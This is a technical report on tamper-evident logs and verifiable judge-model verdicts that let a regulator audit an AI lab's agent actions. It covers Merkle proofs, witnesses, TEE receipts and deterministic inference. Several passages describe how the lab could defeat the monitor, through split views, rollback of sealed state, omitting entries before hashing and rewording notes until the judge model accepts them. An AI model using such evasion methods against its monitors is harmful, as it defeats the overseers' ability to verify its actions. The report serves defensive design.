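Checking one entry in a chain is slow. To confirm that action 412,907 is in a log of 1,000,000, the regulator would need every later entry, or at least its hash, to recompute the final value. A Merkle tree reduces this to about 20 hashes. The log's keeper hashes each entry to make a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until only one value, the root, is left. For the four-entry log:

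$$\ell_i = H(0 \,\|\, e_i), \qquad m_{12} = H(1 \,\|\, \ell_1 \,\|\, \ell_2), \qquad m_{34} = H(1 \,\|\, \ell_3 \,\|\, \ell_4)$$

$$r_4 = H(1 \,\|\, m_{12} \,\|\, m_{34})$$

The 0 and 1 prefixes distinguish leaves from inner nodes. Without them, the lab could pass off the joined pair $\ell_1 \,\|\, \ell_2$ as a log entry, because its hash would match an inner node of the tree.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry belongs to the tree with a given root. To prove that $e_2$ is in the log, the lab sends the regulator $e_2$, $\ell_1$ and $m_{34}$. The regulator hashes $e_2$ to get $\ell_2$, combines it with $\ell_1$ to get $m_{12}$, and combines that with $m_{34}$. If the result equals the root the regulator already holds, $e_2$ is in the log. A substitute entry would pass this test only if the lab had found two inputs with the same hash.

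Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ entries, so a proof for a log of 1,000,000 actions needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Crosby and Wallach built a prototype and tested it on a log of 80 million events. They reported that the proof for one randomly chosen event takes 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

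The checker reads the whole log and can recompute the root, so it does not need inclusion proofs, but they are useful to the regulator before and after the check. If the regulator learns from another source that an agent contacted an outside computer last Tuesday, it can ask the lab to prove that the action is in the log. The proof reveals the entry and 20 hashes, but not the other 999,999 entries. One of those hashes is of the neighbouring entry, and the regulator could test guesses about that entry by hashing them and comparing the results. The lab should therefore add a random number to each entry before hashing, as with any commitment to data that an outsider could guess.

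### Proving that the log has only grown

The lab's agents keep adding entries to the log as they work, so the root keeps changing. The regulator has to know that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries at the end. A consistency proof shows this without including any entries.

Suppose the regulator holds $r_4$ and the log grows to seven entries. The first four fill one complete half of the new tree, and the last three form the other half, whose top value is $m_{567}$. The lab sends $m_{567}$, and the regulator checks that

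$$r_7 = H(1 \,\|\, r_4 \,\|\, m_{567})$$

If the lab had reworded entry 2 in the meantime, the left half of its new tree would no longer hash to $r_4$, and no choice of $m_{567}$ would make the equation hold. When the old log does not exactly fill the left half of the new tree, the proof needs a few more values. To show that a log of seven entries extends one of three, the lab sends $\ell_3$, $\ell_4$, $m_{12}$ and $m_{567}$. The regulator rebuilds the old root from $m_{12}$ and $\ell_3$, then the new root from all four. Because $m_{12}$ and $\ell_3$ go into both calculations, both trees must begin with the same three entries. For a log that has grown from 1,000,000 to 1,010,000 actions, the proof contains at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

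Crosby and Wallach's main contribution was to reduce the work this check takes. In earlier designs, an auditor had to look at every event added between two snapshots, so frequent audits took a lot of computation. Their prototype logged 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 with the signing moved elsewhere. At the lower speed, the lab's 1,000,000 actions would take under ten minutes to log. The prototype also handled more than 8,000 audits per second, according to a presentation by Crosby and Wallach.

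They also found a way for the keeper to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed nothing else. Each entry carries attributes, such as an expiry date, which the tree summarises at every level. The lab might need such deletions if privacy law required it to erase customers' names after a fixed period.

### Certificate Transparency

These proofs are best known for their use in protecting web browsing. A browser trusts a website's key because a certificate authority, a company that browser makers have approved, signed a certificate for it. If an authority issues a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs, where the bank can look for ones it never ordered. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify how these logs work and note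 that the same mechanism could be used to log any kind of data. Some consumer AI services use similar logs to publish hashes of their server software.

The operator of a log regularly publishes a signed tree head, which contains the time, the number of entries, the root and the operator's signature. The signature lets an auditor prove cheating as well as detect it. If the auditor holds two signed heads that no consistency proof can connect, the operator cannot deny having signed both.

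The operator immediately gives the submitter a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, so the submitter doesn't have to wait for the next tree head. An operator may also serve a tree head as old as that period, so a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice the period before anyone can find it, or two days if the period is 24 hours. A regulator who adopts this design should treat the lab's signed promise to log an action as weaker evidence than an inclusion proof.

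According to the specification, which draws on experience with running the first version of the system, the logs neither prevent nor detect bad certificates. Detection depends on monitors, which are programs that read every new entry for site owners or other interested parties, and somebody then has to get the certificate revoked. Some errors are innocent, because a large log runs on several servers that the operator cannot keep perfectly synchronized. One server may not yet have a tree head that another has already published, so an auditor should query the log again before accusing anyone of misconduct.

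Laurie and colleagues also warn that a browser reveals which website its user is visiting when it asks a log for an inclusion proof. A regulator would likewise reveal which action it suspects by asking the lab for proof of that action. It could hide its interest by also requesting proofs for randomly chosen entries, or by having the sealed checker look up the entry.

### Split views and witnesses

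A dishonest operator can keep two logs and show them to different people, which is called a split view. Suppose an employee reports an unapproved connection. The lab shows the employee a tree that contains the entry and gives the regulator a tree that omits it. The lab only appends entries to each tree, so every inclusion proof and consistency proof succeeds. The employee and the regulator can detect the split view only by comparing their tree heads.

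Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can get around their audits in this way, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. They mention gossip, in which users exchange the tree heads they have received, but leave it to others to define how. Crosby and Wallach include such an exchange in their design. Clients must pass each new commitment to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible. The auditors can divide the work as long as one of them checks each commitment.

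Independent witnesses perform the comparison routinely. Each witness stores the last tree head it signed. When the lab presents a new one, the witness requires a consistency proof and signs the new tree head only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. The regulator accepts a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of witnesses that the lab would have to corrupt follows from simple counting. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses, the regulator requires $t$ signatures, and $f$ witnesses are dishonest. A split view needs two conflicting tree heads, which together carry at least $2t$ signatures. Each honest witness signs at most one of them, and each dishonest witness can sign both, so

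$$2t \le (n-f) + 2f, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad f \ge 2t - n$$

With five witnesses, the lab would need to corrupt three if four signatures are required, but only one if three are required. Requiring four signatures makes the log less reliable, however, because it stops whenever two witnesses are offline.

Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper contains an early form of this idea, in which the document's own hash selects the witnesses. The hash seeds a random-number generator that picks $k$ people from a public directory, all of whom must sign. A cheat who controls a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the directory would have to try about $\varepsilon^{-k}$ different hashes before one picked only accomplices. Even if 90% of the people are corrupt, requiring 530 signatures pushes the expected number of tries above $10^{24}$. This scheme would suit a system with thousands of participants better than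 an agreement between one lab and one regulator, where a handful of organisations that both sides have chosen seems more practical.

Witnesses see hashes, not entries, so the lab can involve outsiders without showing them its data. The tree head includes the number of entries, so witnesses can see how active the lab's agents are. If the lab considers this sensitive, it can add dummy entries at a steady rate.

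### Rolling back a sealed program

Witnesses are still needed even if the parties run the log-keeping program inside a TEE and have it sign the tree heads. The TEE stops the lab from altering the program, but the lab still controls the power and the disk.

Suppose the lab copies the program's sealed file when the log has 600,000 entries. Entry 700,000 then records a violation. The lab switches the machine off, puts the old file back and restarts. Sealed storage does not reveal that the file is out of date, so the program continues from entry 600,001, and the lab feeds it a different history. The new tree head carries a genuine signature from an attested program that ran as designed. The lab could get the same result by starting two copies of the program from one file.

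This attack is called a rollback. Crosby and Wallach treat it as a fork in the log, in which the operator abandons one branch and continues on another. If anyone outside holds a tree head from the abandoned branch, the operator cannot produce a consistency proof between that head and a later one from the new branch. The lab's rollback in the example would go undetected only if the lab had sent no tree head outside since entry 600,000.

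One defence is a trusted counter, a number in hardware that can go up but never down. The program increases the counter whenever it saves its state and stores the new number in the sealed file. After a restart, it refuses to run if the number in the file is lower than the counter. But saving the file and increasing the counter are separate steps, and a power cut between them leaves the two numbers different. The recovery rule has to be safe even if the lab deliberately cuts the power at that moment.

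An outside witness can do the same job. At each start, the program sends the witness a nonce and asks for the latest tree head the witness has signed. It continues only if the answer is fresh and its own state matches. Crosby and Wallach generally prefer outside auditing to trusted hardware, because the hardware would have to withstand an attacker with complete physical access. A lab would have that access to a checker in its own building, which is a strong reason to use a witness even if the machine has a counter.

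### A receipt for each model output

The checker can also log what its judge model did. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a standard format in which a program inside a TEE signs one receipt for each inference. The proposal is an individual draft, submitted to the organisation that publishes internet standards, and its author works for Cyntrisec, which has built software that issues such receipts. A typical receipt is smaller than 1 kilobyte, so receipts for the lab's 1,000,000 actions would take up less than a gigabyte. These are the fields that matter most to the regulator:

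| Field in the receipt | How the regulator can check it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model's files | Compare it with the hash of the agreed model |
| Hash of the request | Recompute it from the prompt, rule and log entry |
| Hash of the response | Recompute it from the model's answer |
| Hash of the attestation document | Obtain the document, hash it and verify its signature |
| Measurements of the software | Compare them with those in the attestation document |
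| Nonce | Compare it with the number that the regulator sent |
| Time and sequence number | No independent check; the program supplies both |

To link the receipt's signature to the hardware, the program generates the signing key inside the TEE and includes the public key in the data that the chip attests. On Intel TDX, the program fills the report's 64 free bytes with a hash that covers this key. The regulator verifies the receipt's signature, then checks that the attestation document covers the same key, that the measurements belong to the agreed checker and that debugging is off. Without the key comparison, someone with a stolen signing key could pair it with an attestation from a different machine.

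Tsyrulnikov acknowledges several gaps in what the format proves. The two hashes fix a request and a response, but they do not prove that the model produced that response to that request. Proving this requires trust in the program, so someone must have examined the code behind the measurement. The attestation is usually made when the program starts, so it does not show when a particular inference took place. The sequence number resets after a restart, so it does not protect against rollback. The format also covers only the CPU's TEE, although a large judge model runs mostly on a GPU.

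The software also lags behind the draft. In July 2026, Cyntrisec's implementation met the full requirements only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. On Intel TDX, it put the signing key in a different attestation document from the one the receipt cites. Under the draft's rules, those receipts count as ordinary signed records and do not prove that the inference ran in a TEE.

Short answers are also a problem for a rule-checker, because anyone with a receipt can work out a one-word answer from its hash. A full set of receipts would then reveal a million separate verdicts, although the lab had agreed to release only one. The draft suggests the usual remedy of mixing a secret random value into the hash. The lab and the regulator could agree that the checker discloses this value only for disputed actions.

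The receipts can be added to a Merkle tree as leaves. The signed tree heads then establish the order of the receipts and independent evidence of the date by which each one existed, neither of which a receipt can establish by itself.

### False entries, missing entries and lost logs

A tree head proves only that its entries existed when the operator signed it, not that they are true. An approval signed with an employee's own key is harder for the lab to fake than an unsigned line of text, but the employee may still have signed something false.

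The regulator can detect missing entries only if the lab removes them after the regulator has a tree head that covers them. Suppose the regulator holds a tree head for 1,000,000 actions and the lab submits 990,000. The entry count and the root do not match, so the checker rejects the log. If the lab instead leaves out the 10,000 actions it wants to hide before hashing, it can publish a valid tree head for 990,000, and every proof succeeds. Tsyrulnikov makes the same point about receipts, where a gap in the sequence numbers suggests that some are missing, but an unbroken sequence does not prove that the lab submitted them all.

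The lab can less easily leave actions out of the log if it cannot act without logging. Haber and Stornetta gave the example of a telephone switch that cannot process the next call without linking information from the last one, so each call is added to the chain as it happens. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar order to AI outputs. An independent program first checks a formal proof that the output follows the rules. The company then commits the output, the proof, the time and the program's version to an append-only ledger before acting on the output. This method needs rules precise enough for a computer to decide whether an output follows them, and it does not establish whether the inputs are authentic.

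A gateway at the edge of the network could refuse every outside connection the lab's agents attempt until a witnessed tree head includes a record of it. The regulator would then need inspectors to establish that no cable, wireless link or undeclared computer bypasses the gateway.

The lab can also destroy the log. The regulator would still have the last tree head, which proves that 1,000,000 entries once existed but cannot restore any of them. The lab could deposit encrypted copies with the regulator as the log grows and keep the key. This would protect against a fire or a disk failure, whether accidental or deliberate, but the regulator could not read the copies if the lab claimed to have lost the key. If the lab cannot produce entries it has committed to, the agreement should treat this as a failed check, as with a missing verdict.

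## Deterministic inference: experiments on making a model repeat itself exactly

A receipt in the log contains a hash of the judge model's response. The regulator can check it by running the model again on the same entry, but only if the second run gives exactly the same text, because changing even one comma produces an unrelated hash. Language models on ordinary servers do not reproduce their output that reliably. Since 2025, several groups have run controlled experiments to find out why and what drawbacks the remedies have.

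### Why temperature 0 and a fixed seed are not enough

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The inference engine normally turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random. At temperature 0, it skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit. At higher temperatures, a fixed seed makes the random-number generator produce the same draws each time. Both settings act after the model has computed its logits, so neither helps if the logits differ between runs.

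They can differ because computers round. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, starts from this example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ loses the 0.1. The company added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

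Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. The lab disagrees with the common explanation that results vary because a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. When it multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows, the results for that row differed.

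A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software divides the work among the GPU's cores in whatever way is fastest for that batch size, so the order in which numbers are added can change with the batch size.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the logit for "violation" is the sum of 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −100. The logit for "compliant" is 0.2. At a busy moment, one core adds the four numbers from left to right:

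$$100 + 0.4 \to 100, \qquad 100 + 0.4 \to 100, \qquad 100 - 100 = 0$$

The judge model answers "compliant", since 0.2 is more than 0. At a quiet moment, the software splits the sum between two cores that would otherwise be idle:

$$100 + 0.4 \to 100, \qquad 0.4 - 100 = -99.6, \qquad 100 - 99.6 = 0.4$$

Now the judge model answers "violation". The exact sum is 0.8, so both totals are wrong.

Real errors are much smaller than this and change a token only when the top two logits are nearly equal. A changed token can then change later ones, because the model generates each token from the text so far. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs diverged quickly after the first difference. *Understanding and Mitigating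 Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds the problem most pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. This favors one-word answers for the lab's checker, because each log entry would then have only one token that could change.

### A thousand completions of one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company replaced the kernels, the small GPU programs that each carry out one operation, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

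The model was Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. Secondary accounts sometimes name Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that the company used only to measure speed.

Experiments with more prompts have found the same pattern. The team behind SGLang, a widely used open-source inference engine, ran 50 trials on each of several mixtures of prompts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that these trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and exactly one in every deterministic test. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues changed only the load on SGLang's standard version while it solved 1,319 school mathematics problems, and its answers to 33 of them changed.

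### Adding in the same order whatever the batch

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a request in the same order, no matter how many other requests are in the batch. Operations that process each number separately already have this property on GPUs, but Thinking Machines Lab had to replace the three operations that add up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. The usual kernel gives each token's list to one core, so the squares are always added in the same order. When the batch has fewer tokens than the GPU has cores, a fast kernel splits each list among several cores, which changes the order. The simplest remedy is never to split a list and to leave some cores idle.

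Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time. Kernels divide the result into rectangular tiles and give each tile to a core. For small batches, they may also split the sums inside a tile or switch to a hardware instruction that adds in a different order. The batch-invariant version uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch. In the company's test, it was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library.

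Attention is harder to make repeatable because it combines each token with all the tokens before it. The engine caches intermediate results for those earlier tokens, and it may process a long prompt all at once or in chunks. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 and has 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. It would need only four if all 128 tokens were new, so the sums come out differently. The fix is to put the new tokens into the cache before the kernel runs, so that it always processes one continuous list.

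The kernel must also divide a long list in the same places every time. Ordinary software sets the number of pieces to keep the GPU busy, so it might cut 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 at one moment and five pieces of 200 at another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the piece size instead. With a size of 256, it always cuts 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

### What determinism costs

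Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, another open-source engine, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42. Later work cites an overhead of 61.5%, which is the increase from 26 to 42 seconds.

LMSYS reported an average overhead of 34.35% for SGLang within the same month, and attributed most of what remained to kernels not yet optimised. The two percentages come from different workloads, since LMSYS used fewer but much longer requests. LMSYS also bundled many kernel launches into one submission, which made deterministic mode about 2.8 times as fast. Asad and Grunseid found that the same technique removes most of the delay from GPU encryption, so it would reduce both overheads in a sealed checker. At 20 actions per second, the lab's log takes about 14 hours,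 and an overhead of 34.35% would add nearly five more.

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels lose the flexibility that makes GPUs fast. The matrix kernel they tested reached 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's library. They also object that one user's request for determinism slows down everyone on a shared server. SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer.

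Deterministic inference can slow larger models on several GPUs even more. Xin and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on four H100s. Depending on the load, each output token took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode as in its standard mode, and 2.83 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. They attribute the slowdown to both modes allowing only one conservative kernel per operation. Many faster kernels are also batch-invariant, as long as the engine does not switch between them when the batch changes. Their system, Detent, analyses the code that selects kernels, finds the few values in it that depend on the batch, and replaces them with constants. With constants tuned to the load, each token took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as in standard mode.

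Detent depends on its user to supply batch-invariant kernels. If an input breaks a condition for its fixed choices, the engine stops with an error instead of falling back on another kernel. This is the right behaviour for a rule-checker, since a missing verdict already counts as a failed check.

### Repeatable answers from ordinary kernels

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, keeps the fast kernels and corrects their results afterwards:

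1. The engine writes a group of tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It runs the model over those tokens again in a batch of fixed size, with dummy tokens in any empty places. A fixed size means a fixed order of addition.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the next token from the fixed-size run, and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the cached results for those tokens with the ones from the fixed-size run, then continues from there.

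The second run takes little time because a GPU can process many known tokens at once but must generate new ones one at a time. When one request in 11 needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second. When every request needed one, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. In the worst case, it recomputed about 11% of the tokens.

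Selective determinism is of little use to the lab and the regulator because they need every verdict to be repeatable. The judge model also produces a one-word answer directly from the step where it reads the prompt, and LLM-42 makes that step deterministic just by not mixing requests arbitrarily. The correction loop would be more useful if the judge model had to write out its reasons.

Nobody else sends requests to the checker, so unlike a public service, it can simply process the log in order, always in batches of 64 entries and with the same settings. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a server given exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same output, even with ordinary kernels. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for six image-generation models. Every exact replay of a run matched bit for bit. With the same prompts and seeds but a different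 batch, most images changed, and for one model none of 100 matched.

With fixed batches, a regulator who wants to recheck one disputed entry also needs the 63 others from the same batch. *CoRun* (2026) finds that most ordinary kernels give a token the same result at any position in a batch of a given shape, and it uses padding to keep the shape constant. For the few operations in which position matters, such as some methods of adding results from several GPUs, it uses deterministic versions. The regulator could therefore recheck the disputed entry in a batch of dummy text with the same dimensions, without seeing the other 63. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch around a protected request, and it leaves the engine's standard kernels unchanged.

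### How well the current engines work

vLLM and SGLang now both include a deterministic mode. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 on one H200 GPU. They varied the batch and the size of the chunks in which the engine reads a prompt. They also compared tokens the model wrote itself with the same tokens supplied as part of a prompt, and fresh prompts with ones whose opening was already in the cache. Each comparison required every logit to match bit for bit, which is stricter than requiring the same text. FA3 and Triton are two alternative sets of attention kernels. The totals combine all four tests:

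| Engine and mode | Llama 3.1 8B, matches out of 784 | Gemma 3 4B, matches out of 784 | Gemma 3 4B, batch test only, out of 296 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 282 | 78 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 784 | 209 | 193 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 | 242 |
| SGLang, standard | 269 | 130 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 784 | 291 | 206 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 784 − 382 = 402 | 338 | 256 |
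| Vosti | 784 | 784 | 296 |

On Llama, three of the four deterministic configurations matched every time. On Gemma, all four failed some comparisons in every test, including the batch test, which covers the case the modes are designed to handle. Qin and colleagues caution that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug, because the developers may never have promised a match under those conditions. Still, the parties can't assume that an engine's deterministic mode works for their judge model, so they have to test that model on the version of the engine they use.

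The cache test is especially relevant to the checker. Every request begins with the same prompt and rule text, so the engine can save time by processing that text once and reusing the result. The parties need to know that an entry gets the same verdict whether the engine reuses that computation or repeats it.

Qin and colleagues designed the Vosti engine so that they could prove it is deterministic. One machine-checked proof shows that the engine gives the kernels the right inputs for a request, whatever else is running. Another shows that the kernels perform the same arithmetic in the same order. The proofs assume that the compiler correctly turns the kernels' source code into GPU instructions. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode. If the parties can accept Vosti's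 limited choice of models, a proof of this kind is much better evidence than a finite set of tests.

### Agreement between different GPUs

The regulator may want to rerun the judge model on its own machine, which may have a different type of GPU. Batch-invariant kernels do not ensure identical output across GPU types, because NVIDIA's libraries select different kernels for different GPUs. The tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices fastest, also round differently from one GPU generation to the next, and NVIDIA does not document how.

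In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. At temperature 0, with the common 16-bit number format BF16, the same model produced different text on at least two of the GPUs for between 31% and 100% of the test problems. LayerCast, an earlier remedy that does the arithmetic in 32-bit numbers, reduced this to at most 0.51%.

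Cooper and colleagues aimed for exact agreement in the linear layers, the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. Their system, ReproFuse, uses the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, whose results a public standard specifies to the bit, instead of tensor cores. It also sets the order of addition from the matrix sizes alone. In every case tested, the linear layers' outputs matched bit for bit on all three GPUs. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the final text differed on only one problem, by one token. The team traced this to the H100's attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Nobody has yet shown the same agreement between GPUs from different manufacturers, which the team calls an open problem.

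These measurements allow a rough estimate for one-word verdicts. A word can flip only if the change of GPU shifts the gap between the top two logits by more than the gap itself. In the data from Cooper and colleagues, the share of tokens with a gap below a small value $x$ was about $\rho x$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17. The median shift $\Delta$ in BF16 was 0.063. Only half of the shifts go in the direction that closes the gap, so the chance of a flip is about

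$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\Delta, \qquad \text{or between 0.0019 and 0.0054}$$

If the judge model's answers behave like the tokens in those tests, a different GPU would change 1,900 to 5,400 of the lab's 1,000,000 verdicts. With LayerCast's median shifts of 0.000018 and 0.000036, about three at most would change. Because the formula is linear, more precise arithmetic makes flips rarer but never rules them out. Even three flips matter here, unlike in most uses of a language model, because a single flag decides the verdict on the whole log.

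### Agreement between different kernels

*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) prevents differences in rounding by changing the model's number format. It uses quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. In the INT8 format, each weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, and a shared scale converts the weights back into fractions. Whole numbers add up exactly in any order. The largest possible product in Chen's models was $128 \times 127 = 16{,}256$, so a 32-bit total can hold more than 132,000 products without overflowing.

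Two INT8 kernels can therefore disagree only at the end, when they multiply the total by two scales and round. With three significant digits, a total of 457, and scales of 0.37 and 0.29, the order of multiplication changes the result:

$$(457 \times 0.37) \times 0.29 \to 169 \times 0.29 \to 49.0$$
$$457 \times (0.37 \times 0.29) \to 457 \times 0.107 \to 48.9$$

With scales of 0.1 and 0.01, both orders give 0.457, because multiplying by a power of ten only moves the decimal point. Computers work in binary, so powers of two have the same effect.

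Chen requantised Qwen3 models of three sizes with power-of-two scales. Two kernels that had produced different text on all eight test prompts then produced identical text on all eight, at every size. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by −0.28% to +0.48%. An earlier attempt had raised perplexity by 157% because it changed the scales without recalculating the weights to match.

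The loss of accuracy is small enough to make this attractive for a judge model, but the evidence comes from one author, one type of GPU, one family of models and one pair of kernels. Chen also planted five kinds of fault in the final multiplication and rounding. A test that allowed the smallest possible rounding difference missed all five, so any scheme that accepts approximate matches could miss similar faults. A test that required exact equality, which is possible only with power-of-two scales, caught one.

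### A checklist for the judge model

The manifest already lists what the lab could change to influence a verdict. For the regulator to reproduce the verdict, the agreement has to fix some further details that may look harmless:

| Setting | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash, shape and order of the files | Another release under the same name is another model |
| Quantisation | Number format, scales and method of calculating them | Chen found that 6.42% of the stored weights changed when one division used a more precise format |
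| Engine version | Engine, libraries, compiler and GPU driver | An update can replace a kernel without any change to the model |
| Kernels | One fixed configuration per operation, with automatic tuning switched off | Cooper and colleagues repeated a tuning search on the same GPU and got a different choice for one of nine matrix shapes |
| GPU type | Exact model | Different types round and add differently |
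| Parallel layout | Number of GPUs and the method of combining their results | With two GPUs the order of addition cannot matter, since $a+b=b+a$; with more, it can |
| Batches and cache | Batch shape, chunk size and whether the engine reuses prompt openings | Each can change the order of addition |
| Decoding rule | Temperature 0 and a rule for ties, or a sampling method with a seed for each request | Two tokens can have exactly equal logits |
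| Prompt template | The final sequence of tokens, including any date | The text may change from one day to the next |

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) also counts the connections between GPUs among the factors that affect a model's behaviour, so the parties may want to record these connections as part of the parallel layout.

A prompt template can change the prompt between runs, which is easy to overlook. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the date change alone produced differences of up to 37.6% that looked like a hardware problem. If the checker ran on Friday and the regulator repeated the run on Monday, the judge model would receive a different prompt. Setting the date to a constant solves this.

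The parties should also test the finished configuration before relying on it. They could run 1,000 sample entries alone, in full batches, in a different order and after a restart, and compare the logits each time. Comparing only the answers would miss small differences in the logits that could change the answer in a closer case later.

### Repeatable, correct and stable

Qin and colleagues define determinism as equal inputs leading to equal output, and state that the output need not be correct. A program that answers "compliant" to everything is therefore deterministic. If the judge model misclassifies "fine, same set-up as Tuesday" as approval of a connection, every re-execution will reproduce the mistake, and the matching hashes may make the wrong answer look more trustworthy than it is. Measuring how often the model errs requires testing it on entries whose correct answers are known.

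Repeatability makes errors easier to deal with. If the lab disputes a flag, both sides can rerun the entry and see the same answer, so neither can dismiss it as a glitch, and they can argue about the rule or the evidence. But determinism also hides cases in which the model is almost undecided. If "violation" leads "compliant" by a logit gap of 0.01, the model gives "violation" a probability of about 50.2%, yet a deterministic checker will answer "violation" every time. The checker could record the gap and send any entry whose gap is below an agreed threshold to the dispute procedure.

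Determinism does not guarantee stability under rewording. If an employee rewords a message as "OK, same arrangement as Tuesday" without changing its meaning, the model receives a different input, and determinism places no limit on how far its answer may change. Determinism also helps a lab that rewords its approval notes offline until the judge model accepts them, because the sealed copy is then certain to accept them too. A nondeterministic checker might sometimes reject a borderline note.

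Asking the same deterministic model the same question again gives no new information. The parties could instead agree on five versions of the prompt that word the rule differently, put all five in the manifest, and treat an entry as disputed if the answers differ. This would catch some unstable judgements, though not an error that all five versions share. It would also take five times as long, or almost three days for the lab's 1,000,000 actions at 20 per second.

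## Checking a verdict without trusting the chip: re-execution and zero-knowledge proofs

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. A lab that has extracted a signing key from one of its processors can attach a valid signature to any verdict. The regulator can guard against this by checking the verdict itself, either by repeating the computation or by requiring a mathematical proof that the lab carried it out correctly.

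### What one honest rerun shows

If inference is deterministic, the correct computation has only one possible output, so one honest rerun of a log entry is enough to expose a false answer, even if ten dishonest machines have confirmed it.

Whoever repeats the computation needs the log entry, which the lab wants to keep private. The rerun could take place in a second TEE, or on a computer that the regulator buys and keeps in a locked room in the lab's building, with no network connection and guards from both sides. With the locked room, the regulator doesn't have to rely on the lab's hardware, and the data never leave the building. But the computer needs the same type of GPU as the checker, so a flaw that the manufacturer built into that type would affect both runs.

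### EigenAI's challenge procedure

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a platform that checks a model's outputs by rerunning them. They work for Eigen Labs, a blockchain company, and the uses they have in mind include trading bots and models that settle bets on prediction markets. A model that settles bets has much the same job as the judge model, since it rules on disputed facts for people who don't trust each other. The procedure works as follows:

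1. The client signs a request that fixes the model, the software image, the GPU type, the driver version, the decoding rule and the random seed.
2. The operator of the GPU runs the model and signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output.
3. The operator encrypts the request and the output, then publishes the ciphertext and the receipt in a storage system that keeps them available for disputes.
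4. A challenge window opens, during which the result is provisional. Anyone can ask a few randomly chosen verifiers to rerun the request, or can file a formal challenge.
5. After a formal challenge, each member of a committee of verifiers starts a TEE. Several servers hold shares of the decryption key, and they release their shares only to a TEE with a valid attestation.
6. Each TEE decrypts the request, reruns it and votes on whether the bytes match. If fewer than two thirds of the votes confirm the result, the operator loses a deposit and the committee's majority output replaces the disputed one.

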